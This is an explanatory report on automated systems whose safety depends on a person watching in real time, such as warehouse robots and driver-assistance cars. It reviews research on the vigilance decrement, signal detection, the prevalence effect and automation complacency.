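# Vigilance dependencies: autonomous systems whose safety rests on a person watching in real time

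## What is a vigilance dependency?

A vigilance dependency is a design that keeps a hazard under control only if a person notices the hazard unprompted and acts in time. The phrase is descriptive and is not a standard engineering term. Many automated systems in development have a vigilance dependency because engineers do not yet trust the machine alone and assign an employee to catch its mistakes. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was operating under this kind of arrangement. Some products on sale also have one, such as cars that steer themselves while the driver has to keep watching the road.

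An automated system has a vigilance dependency when the person monitoring it is the only safety layer left between a hazard and an injury. Vigilance is sustained attention that a person keeps up in order to detect rare, unpredictable events. A night guard needs it, but a cashier mostly does not, because each new customer brings the cashier's attention back. In this report, a monitor is always the person whose task is to watch an automated system and intervene, not a screen or a sensor. A safety layer is one of several separate means of preventing or limiting an accident, such as a fence, an emergency brake, an alarm or a monitor.

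### Three tests

A design has a vigilance dependency for a particular hazard if all of these hold:

1. The hazard stays under control only if a person notices it.
2. Nothing alerts that person in time.
3. Nothing else acts if the person does not.

The tests overlap a little, but each points to a different fix: removing the hazard, adding an alarm, or adding a device that acts without a person.

A hypothetical warehouse robot meets all three conditions. It carries pallets down an aisle at 1.5 metres a second, and its camera recognises people who stand or walk but sometimes misses a worker who crouches at a low shelf. The company knows this, so it posts an attendant with a stop button at the end of the aisle. When the camera misses somebody six metres ahead, the attendant has less than four seconds to notice the danger and press the button. No horn sounds, because the robot has detected nothing.

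Now suppose that engineers lay a pressure mat along the shelves, and a horn sounds whenever someone steps on it while the robot is moving. If the horn sounds early enough, the attendant can do paperwork between alarms and the dependency disappears. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. The warehouse robot covers 40 metres in that time. A horn that gives four seconds' warning may be no help to an attendant who is adding up invoices, even if it helps one who is already looking up.

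Engineers could instead fit a soft bumper that cuts the motor on contact and limit the robot's speed so that a collision causes a bruise at worst. The attendant could then fall asleep without putting anyone in serious danger. Engineers could also fence the aisle and wire the gate so that the robot cannot move while a person is inside, and the attendant would no longer need to watch for people in its path.

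The dependency can also come back. Say the company chose the bumper, and a year later a manager doubles the robot's speed to clear a backlog of orders. The bumper still cuts the motor, but the loaded robot now takes two metres to stop and can break a leg. The attendant's job hasn't changed, but a worker's safety once again depends on whether the attendant happens to be looking. A dependency also belongs to a particular hazard rather than to the whole machine, so a bumper that protects crouching workers doesn't protect anyone from a pallet that slides off the top.

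### Why such a design is brittle

A brittle system performs well until attention lapses and then fails completely, with no intermediate protection. Most lapses are harmless because a lapse causes harm only when it coincides with a hazard. If an attendant looks at a phone for ten minutes while the aisle is empty, there is no accident and the lapse does not appear in the records.

This is why a good record gives little warning. Suppose the camera fails to see a crouching worker once in every 2,000 trips, on average. Over 1,000 trips, the chance that this never happens is about 61 percent. So a warehouse whose attendant never looks up will probably finish its first 1,000 trips without an injury, with the same record as a warehouse whose attendant is perfect. Managers therefore cannot tell from the clean record whether the attendant is effective.

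When a design has more layers of protection, its weaknesses tend to come to light through less serious injuries. With the slow robot and the soft bumper, an unseen worker gets a bruise and files a report, and the company learns that its camera misses people who crouch. Without the bumper, the company may learn this from a serious injury.

### Four jobs called "human in the loop"

People often answer worries about automation by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers jobs with little in common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the person has to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. Preventing harm can itself mean watching for trouble or answering an alarm, which make different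 demands on a person. To discuss vigilance, it helps to separate four roles.

| Role | In the warehouse | What prompts the person | Does it need vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watcher | Watches the aisle and presses stop | Nothing | Yes |
| Responder to an alarm | Does other work until the horn sounds | The horn | No, but the person must be close by and able to act |
| Approver of single actions | Lets the robot into the aisle each time it requests entry | Each request | Not by design; each request needs judgement |
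| Reviewer afterwards | Goes through last week's recordings for near misses | A schedule | Not in real time; the work needs thoroughness |

The difference between watching and responding is easy to overlook. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard for classifying driving automation, distinguishes the two as monitoring and receptivity. It gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it beforehand. Receptivity requires only that a person can turn their attention to a signal when it comes, while monitoring requires them to pay attention without a signal to prompt them.

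Approvers are a harder case than the table suggests. An approval prompt is a request by an AI agent for a person's permission to take an action. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps with software tools, with little or no human direction between them.) The prompt alerts the person to the request, but not to any danger in it. If the warehouse robot requests entry 500 times a day and one request in a month is unsafe, the approver is again looking for a rare event among many harmless ones, which can recreate a vigilance dependency.

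A reviewer has more time than someone watching in real time, but less power to intervene. Reviewing last week's recordings may lead the company to replace the camera, but it cannot stop a collision that has already happened. Saghafian and colleagues say an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the ability to intervene. An attendant whose stop button is broken lacks that ability, however closely he watches.

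### The SAE driving levels

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the system and the person divide the work. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels the driver must "constantly supervise", according to PAVE's public chart *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From here on, "driver assistance" means Level 2. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, but the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system also drives under limited conditions, but nobody needs to take over. If it cannot continue, it reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a reasonably safe state such as a controlled stop. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but without the limits on conditions.

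Level 2 has a vigilance dependency for any hazard that the system cannot recognise and no other device on the car handles. Automatic emergency braking is one such device. SAE does not count it as driving automation because it acts only for a moment, but it can still save an inattentive driver. At Level 3, the person no longer has to watch but must take over when the car asks. The car therefore has to keep driving for at least several seconds after its request. According to an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), this means the vehicle must deal with any time-critical emergency itself and hand over only afterwards.

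Carmakers have been moving away from Level 3 systems. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz is likely to do much the same, while hands-free Level 2 systems spread. Level 3 is expensive, works in few places, and makes the manufacturer liable while it is engaged. With hands-free Level 2, the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road.

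SAE assigns a level by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, so the level doesn't show whether a prototype depends on a person's attention. A Level 4 design remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to supervise it and intervene. Job titles can also mislead. The employee who monitors a prototype from the driver's seat is usually called a safety driver, but SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver". In the SAE levels, a "fallback-ready" person waits for a request to intervene. A safety driver who does the same may wait too long, because a prototype that has failed to recognise a hazard will not issue a request in response to it.

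### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers seldom intend to make safety depend on someone's unbroken attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how they end up doing so anyway. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, where an operator oversees a largely automatic plant. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines it more sharply as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

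Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The operator generally still has to watch that the automatic system is working properly and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

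Automation makes people worse at taking over. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. That sense of timing fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noticed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in a hurry doesn't have time to do this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

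Drawing on Norman Mackworth's experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible" and had to be done by an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. It is also odd to ask the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well, when the company installed it because it could do the job better than the operator.

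People detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement, but they still detect some after half an hour. "Impossible" is therefore too strong if it means that they catch nothing. The paper is also an argument based on other people's studies and some observation of plants, not an experiment. Of its two complaints, fading skill matters less on the road than in a control room, because a safety driver who only has to brake has probably not forgotten how. Failing attention matters more on the road, because a driver may have two seconds to work out what is happening, while a plant operator may have several minutes.

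Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, a person has too little time to respond even if the failure is obvious. For these cases, she held that a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

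## Why do people miss rare events when they keep watch?

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions, then reproduced the dullest part of the job in a laboratory. He published the results in 1948, and Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on visual attention from them. Psychologists have replicated the basic finding many times but still disagree about what causes it and how far it applies outside the laboratory.

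### Mackworth's clock test

In one experiment, people spent two hours watching a line like the hand of a clock jump around a blank white background in regular steps. They had to report each time it made an occasional double jump. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the theories and evidence, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

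*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, includes three curves that show the share of signals people caught over time. The curves come from different laboratories, whose tasks had about 30 signals an hour. On the best curve, people caught about 85 percent of the signals at the start and about 75 percent at the end. On the other two, they caught around 70 percent at the start and just above 50 percent at the end, which came after 80 minutes on one curve and two hours on the other.

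So people missed many signals before they had time to tire. On the best curve, fresh observers missed 15 percent of signals, and the miss rate rose by another 10 percentage points over the rest of the watch. The signals also came fairly often, once every two minutes, while someone watching a machine that usually works may wait days for one.

Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection over time. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any company whose main safeguard is an instruction to stay alert.

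The smooth curve also comes partly from averaging across people. Parasuraman and Jiang pointed out in 2012 that individuals rarely follow it, even when the group does, so a manager can't use it to predict when a particular person's attention will decline.

### Signal detection theory

A person who misses a target may have been unable to tell it from the background, or they may have half-noticed something and decided it was probably nothing. Signal detection theory separates these two cases.

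As Gawron explains in *The Watching* (2019), the theory assumes that the world produces some neural activity in the observer whether or not a target is there. This activity varies around a low average when there is no target and a higher average when there is one. In both cases it follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap, so some harmless scenes look more suspicious than some dangerous ones.

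Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell a target from the background. It is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the person requires before reporting a target. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so only higher sensitivity can reduce both at once.

The theory also gives the best place to put the criterion. Call β the number of times more likely the evidence must be under "target" than under "no target" before the observer should report one. Then:

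β = [P(no target) ÷ P(target)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If both kinds of error are equally bad and both kinds of correct answer are equally good, the second bracket equals 1 and only the frequency of targets matters.

Suppose someone checks X-ray images of bags for knives with good sensitivity (d′ = 3). If half the bags contain a knife, β is 1 and the best criterion lies midway between the two averages, 1.5 standard deviations from each. The checker misses about 7 percent of the knives and stops about 7 percent of the harmless bags.

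If only one bag in 100 contains a knife, β rises to 99. The best criterion, measured from the "no target" average, is then d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ = 1.5 + 1.53 = 3.03. That is just above the average evidence a knife produces, so the checker misses about 51 percent of the knives.

| Share of bags with a knife | β | Knives missed | False alarms per 10,000 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7% | 668 |
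| 10% | 9 | 22% | 128 |
| 1% | 99 | 51% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 79% | Fewer than 1 |

The checker's eyesight and effort are the same in every row. The strict criterion misses about half the knives, but it minimises the total number of errors. In 10,000 bags containing 100 knives, it produces 51 misses and 12 false alarms, or 63 errors. The old criterion would have produced 7 misses and 661 false alarms, or 668 errors.

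A missed knife is worse than a needless search. If it is 99 times as bad, β goes back to 1 and the checker should again miss only 7 percent, but will open 661 harmless bags to find 93 knives. An airport might accept that, but it is harder to imagine a safety driver braking hard for seven false hazards to catch each real one.

These figures describe an ideal observer, and real people differ from it. Gawron lists four doubts that the psychologist Donald Broadbent raised in 1971. The curves may not be normal and equally wide, the evidence may not fit on a single scale, people may not know how likely each piece of evidence is, and they may not be rational. So the example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

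### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested it in 1969 by showing people a row of six disks every two seconds. The share of trials in which one disk was slightly larger than the others varied from 2 to 36 percent. *The vigilance decrement* reports that when larger disks were more common, people caught a higher proportion of them but also gave more false alarms. People had become readier to say yes, since better eyesight would have reduced false alarms.

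This differs from the vigilance decrement because a well-informed observer should use a strict criterion from the first minute of a watch. Even a rested monitor who knows that targets are rare will miss a larger share of them than one who expects them to be common.

This also means that improving a machine can make the person monitoring it miss a larger share of the moments when they must step in. Suppose engineers reduce those moments from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The ideal observer in the table now misses 79 percent of them instead of 51 percent. In 100,000 moments, the number missed falls from about 513 to about 79. That is still a large gain, but misses fall only about six and a half times, even though the machine needs intervention a tenth as often.

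The two effects may be connected. Trainers tend to pack many signals into a short course, so operators start work expecting far more signals than they will get. Angus Craig proposed in 1978 that they then gradually report fewer, until their rate of reports matches the real rate of signals. He found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. On his account, part of the decrement occurs because people correctly learn that signals are rare.

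Gawron describes a less benign version, the vicious circle hypothesis, in which observers estimate how common signals are from how often they report one. As they become stricter about what counts as a signal, they report fewer, conclude that signals are rarer than they thought, and become stricter still. Because nobody tells them about the signals they missed, they would end up stricter than the true frequency of signals justifies.

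### What gets worse during a watch?

The first two teams to apply signal detection theory to the decrement, both in 1963, disagreed. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter, although detections did not fall in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that sensitivity declined.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman suggested a way to reconcile such results. He sorted the published experiments by type and found that sensitivity fell only when two conditions held together. Events had to come quickly, and the person had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, as when listening for a slightly louder tone in a stream of tones. A person listening for a tone in bursts of noise could judge each burst on its own, so that task did not meet the second condition. In his own experiment with these sounds, listeners made fewer reports of all kinds over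 time in every version of the task, most likely because they adopted a stricter criterion.

See and colleagues analysed 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of their 138 conditions. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected that many such findings could be an artefact. If people hardly ever give false alarms, a stricter criterion cannot push false alarms much lower, so only the hits fall and the result looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

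To show this, they asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in names of creatures without four legs, as lures, so that people would make enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, people still became more cautious over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Other researchers criticised their reasoning and methods, and *The vigilance decrement* fairly points out that the original researchers had ignored large parts of the literature. It concludes that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that nobody has grounds to dismiss them all.

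In 1963, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised a third possibility, that the person may not be paying attention. Someone who has looked away, dozed off or started to daydream reports nothing, and so makes neither hits nor false alarms. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that can detect such lapses and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that later studies with the same method found solid evidence only for the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses.

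Lapses are probably the worst of the three for somebody monitoring a vehicle. A driver who is looking at a phone is still as able to recognise pedestrians, and as willing to report them, as before. So a clearer windscreen display or a stronger sense of how serious a miss is wouldn't help until the driver looked up.

### Rival explanations of the decrement

Signal detection theory describes how performance changes but does not explain why. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and the main ones lead to conflicting advice.

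Some researchers think that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replenish it. If so, performance should decline more steeply on harder tasks, and several experiments have found that it does. Lack of sleep also seems to worsen the decline, as one would expect if the person started with less of the resource. On this view, designers should make targets easier to see and remove other demands on the person watching.

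"Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful", a 2008 paper by Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, is the best-known statement of this view. People who do demanding vigilance tasks rate the workload as high, and afterwards they report more distress and less engagement. These findings count against the idea that monitoring is easy because the person is sitting still. In an earlier paper that Gawron quotes, Warm, Dember and Hancock even called underload "a myth".

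But the ratings do not establish the cause, since a task could be exhausting because it is boring and the person has to keep bringing their attention back to it. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, add that depletion doesn't easily explain why performance falls so quickly, or why it recovers so quickly after a short break.

The opposite view is that monotony causes the misses. With too little to do, people start to respond mechanically, and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. If so, a more demanding or varied task should help. Ariga and Lleras found in 2011 that people did worse on a plain vigilance task than on one combined with a second task, and other researchers have improved performance by making the task more engaging. People also report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on. This view implies that designers should give the person watching more to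 do. But, as Sharpe and Tyndall note, people also get worse over time at complex and engaging tasks, which leave less room for responding mechanically.

Both camps could be right about different tasks. In 2022, Luna and colleagues tested three levels of mental load and found a marked decline at the low and high levels but none at the middle one. A later experiment did not reproduce this result, so it is not a dependable guide for designers.

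A third group of theories treats the decrement as a change in what people do with their attention. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that total attention stays constant and that mind-wandering is the default state. Keeping attention on the task requires control, and as control weakens, more attention goes to other thoughts. Kurzban and colleagues proposed an economic explanation in 2013, in which people constantly and unconsciously compare the value of the task with the value of whatever else they could be doing. When nothing happens on the screen, they more and more often judge the alternatives to be more worthwhile.

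If people miss rare events because watching doesn't seem worth the effort, rewards should help. Reteig and colleagues tested this in 2019 by offering rewards during a watch, and performance improved only briefly. Motivation therefore matters, but higher pay seems unlikely to keep monitors attentive for hours.

Evidence also supports older theories based on arousal, meaning general bodily alertness. Gawron reports that caffeine, nicotine and loud noise reduce the decrement, and that people keep watch better under the threat of electric shock. But these theories do not easily explain why newly trained operators decline more than experienced ones, even though the novices seem more motivated and more aroused. Craig's account, in which novices expect too many signals, fits that result better.

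Neither of the 2025 reviews settles on one explanation. *The vigilance decrement* finds some truth in each and expects several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the situation. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also treats the effect as having many causes, and notes that researchers do not always find a decline. This makes a monitor's job harder to design, because adding work might sharpen one person's attention and overload another's. A designer would have to test the arrangement on the actual task.

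### Is the decrement a laboratory product?

Few real jobs resemble the laboratory task of watching a clock hand. Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that laboratory results do not carry over neatly to real work. One reason, which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler also raised in their 2015 study of pilots, is that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from watching, which may limit the decline in vigilance.

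Peter Hancock, who had co-written the paper that called underload a myth, made a more radical objection in 2013. He called the decrement "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by the treatment itself. In his view, experimenters produce the decrement by imposing an artificial watch on people, with displays that bore them and leave them no sense of control. This view has some support, since Scerbo and colleagues found in 1993 that people did better at a vigilance task when they could set its pace.

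*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* responds to Hancock with evidence from more realistic settings. In studies of automated driving, drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, and researchers have seen similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Melrose and colleagues (2019) found the effect in jumping spiders as well as people. Over three watch periods of about four minutes each, the people's detection rate fell from about 80 to 70 percent, and the spiders' from 57 to 40 percent. The spiders' decline makes it hard to attribute the effect to resentment among bored undergraduates, although the spiders were also tested in a laboratory.

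If Hancock is right that imposed watches, dull displays and lack of control cause the decrement, safety drivers should experience it too, because their job has all three. They sit behind a wheel turned by somebody else's software, at a pace they did not choose, and wait for a mistake. Their job is more like Mackworth's clock than ordinary driving is, because an ordinary driver is always doing something that requires looking at the road.

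*The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026) found only twelve empirical studies of vigilance at work, covering the military, healthcare, nuclear plants, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Performance consistently declined within 5 to 15 minutes, sooner than Mackworth's half-hour suggests. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, so it shows that the decline occurs with realistic displays but tells us less about a real shift with colleagues, interruptions and something at stake.

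Many of the effect sizes in that review exceed 0.7 on a scale called partial eta squared. This measure leaves out variation that other factors in the experiment explain, including steady differences between people when each person is tested against themselves. The values therefore don't support the interpretation by Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. A small drop can score highly if nearly everyone shows it. High values are a sign that the decline is consistent, but they don't measure how many drowning swimmers a lifeguard would miss.

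In an older experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people each spent two hours watching a simulated air traffic display with 16 aircraft symbols, looking for ten changes every half-hour. They took significantly longer to detect the changes as the session went on. The choice of measure matters because a slow detection may still be good enough in air traffic control but can amount to a miss on a road.

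### Trained people at real tasks

In the lifeguard studies that Sharpe, Horne and Blacker discuss, vigilance began to decline after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. The decline was smaller in more experienced lifeguards and also depended on their working memory and the number of people in the water, but none of these factors eliminated it. Sharpe led both this research and the review of occupations, so neither independently confirms the other.

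Unlike volunteers at a clock test, experienced operators know the process, so they can predict where trouble is likely and look there first. Mumaw and colleagues described such strategies among nuclear plant operators in 2000, and Sharpe, Horne and Blacker accept that these can reduce the decline. This works best where danger builds gradually and gives signs. A plant operator can see a temperature rising and check it more often, but a safety driver gets no comparable warning that the software is about to misread a pedestrian.

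It would therefore be wrong to apply Mackworth's percentages to a trained monitor in a vehicle, because the size of the decline depends on the task, and some people show none at some tasks. But trained people still have lapses. They cannot limit these to quiet moments, and telling them to concentrate does not reliably prevent them.

Training does little to reduce the prevalence effect, because an expert's low expectation of danger is usually accurate. Gawron reports that new operators' performance declines less during a watch if their training contains few signals. In terms of signal detection theory, such training may simply make operators require stronger evidence from the start before they report a signal. A trainer who measured only the decline would count that as a success, even if the operators caught no more targets than before.

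## Why does reliable automation make people watch it less?

Mackworth's volunteers had to find every signal themselves, but someone who monitors an automated system only has to find the ones the system misses. The better the system's record, the less reason the person has to look. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The word "complacency" was in use long before anyone measured the effect. NASA's 1976 coding manual for aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well.

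### The 1993 flight-simulator experiments

The best-known measurement is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same laboratory, appears to describe the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments in more detail.

In that experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. They also watched four gauges, though a computer handled most of this task. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. If the computer detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed it,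 a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The experimenters told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, because the gauges were automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed.

The computer's reliability stayed constant for twelve participants. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for six of them, and 9 of the 16 for the other six. For another twelve participants, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both groups of twelve therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 faults per block, so the prevalence effect cannot explain a difference between them.

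The two groups did about equally well in the first block, but the group with varying reliability did better in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80 percent of the faults that the computer missed. The constant-reliability group stayed far below that, with an average usually quoted from the 1993 paper as about a third. Both groups had been good at the task when they did it by hand, and they did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the more alert group had not neglected its other work.

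For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total failure. The constant group, which now had 16 faults to catch in every block, improved but still did worse than the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and each later encounter that fits the view strengthens it. A computer that behaves the same way in every block soon looks familiar, even if it misses seven faults out of 16, whereas people can't form a settled view of one that keeps changing.

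Surprisingly, among people whose computer had constant reliability, those with the more reliable computer did not catch a significantly different share of its misses from those with the less reliable one. But each group had only six people, so even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. The experiment is much stronger evidence that steady performance reduces checking than that the level of reliability makes no difference.

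The share of faults that the person and the computer catch together also matters. If people catch a third of what the better constant computer misses, the pair catches about 92 percent of all faults. The varying computer catches only 72 percent on average, but with a person who catches 80 percent of the rest, the pair reaches 94 percent. So a worse machine with an alert monitor can slightly outperform a better one with a complacent monitor. A computer that catches 99 percent of faults on its own still beats both pairs, so this isn't a reason to make machines worse.

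In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the computer's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. So complacency in this laboratory depended on having something else to do. A safety driver's only official task is also to watch, but the result may not apply to driving. Drivers can bring other things to do, and the gauges went wrong several times in ten minutes, which left people little time to get bored.

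### One failure in a session, and a 40-minute drive

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman addressed the second of those problems in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). They used the same kind of simulator, but the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. People who also had the other two tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only watched, and fewer people noticed a late failure than an early one. One failure in half an hour is closer to real monitoring than seven in ten minutes. But because each person either notices the one failure or misses it, the experiment provides little evidence of how reliable any individual is.

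In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, and their only task was to watch for hazards. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, as people do in ordinary vigilance experiments.

These drivers had no competing task, yet they got worse, while the people who only watched gauges in 1993 did well. One possible reason is that a pointer away from its usual position is easy to recognise, whereas recognising a road hazard takes some judgement. The results also do not establish that the drivers had come to trust the car. Their performance may have declined for the same reasons as that of Mackworth's volunteers, who had no automation to trust. In practice, fatigue and growing trust can affect a driver at the same time, since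 each hour on the road is tiring and adds evidence that the car can manage.

Researchers are less sure how drivers behave when they supervise a car that steers itself. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, call the earlier findings mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but results varied across studies, as they did on whether drivers' mental workload changed.

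### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output without checking it enough. Suppose the warehouse robot's screen shows that the aisle is clear, and the attendant opens the gate although a boot is sticking out from behind a shelf. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because he acted on wrong advice. If he misses the boot because no horn sounded, he has made an error of omission.

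Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a 1999 experiment with students on a flight simulator. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that flagged events needing attention. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, most students followed the advice.

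An error of omission is hard to distinguish from complacency, because in both cases a person doesn't check for problems because the machine hasn't reported any. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey therefore argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention and they neglect the automated one. Bias occurs when a person gives too little attention to evidence that could contradict the machine's advice.

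The distinction between complacency and bias still matters for design. A camera that checks where a driver is looking may detect complacency, but it cannot detect bias in someone who looks straight at the contradicting evidence without taking it in. Manzey and his colleagues have seen people do this in experiments.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and bias persisted despite training, instructions, or working in a team.

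Some kinds of training help a little. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, some trainees on a simulated process plant experienced failures of its diagnostic aid, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but they were not clearly less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

### When looking away is rational

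All these experiments count missed failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that the person was complacent. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). A person with several things to watch has to divide their time, and it makes sense to look less often at a source that seldom goes wrong. Even someone who divides their time perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

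In the 1993 experiment, each fault stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognised every fault they saw would catch a third of them. So people who detected about a third of the faults could still have been checking the gauges more than 20 times in every ten-minute block, while concentrating on the other two tasks, as the experimenters had asked.

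A small calculation shows how often a person ought to look. Let *w* be the time for which a fault stays visible and *T* the time between glances, where *T* is at least as long as *w*. Let λ be the number of faults per second, *c* the cost of one glance and *L* the cost of missing a fault. A glance costs something because it takes attention away from other work. The chance of catching any one fault is *w*/*T*, so:

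Cost per second = *c*/*T* + λ*L*(1 − *w*/*T*) = λ*L* + (*c* − λ*Lw*)/*T*

If λ*Lw* is greater than *c*, the second term is negative, and the person should make *T* as short as is useful, which is *w*. If λ*Lw* is less than *c*, the term is positive, and the person should never look. Anything in between can be best only if the two are equal. As engineers make a machine more reliable, λ falls, and at some point the best policy switches from constant checking to none.

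With the better constant computer, two faults in ten minutes needed a person, so a glance was worthwhile only if missing a fault was more than 30 times as bad as the joystick and fuel errors the glance caused. With the worse computer, a miss had to be only about nine times as bad. Nobody had told the participants how bad a miss was, so they could not have worked out whether a glance was worthwhile.

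*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a more detailed model to the same kind of flight simulation. Unlike in the simple calculation, the best monitoring strategy in this model doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which supports complacency as an explanation. But they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less efficient.

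Moray and Inagaki's defence works less well when a miss could kill someone. Suppose a test car fails to recognise a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, and the safety driver has two seconds to notice. A glance at the road is then worthwhile only if a death is more than 1.8 million times as bad as the effort of glancing, which means worse than 500 hours of attention if each glance takes one second. Almost anyone would say it is, so the driver ought to look at the road at least every two seconds for the whole shift.

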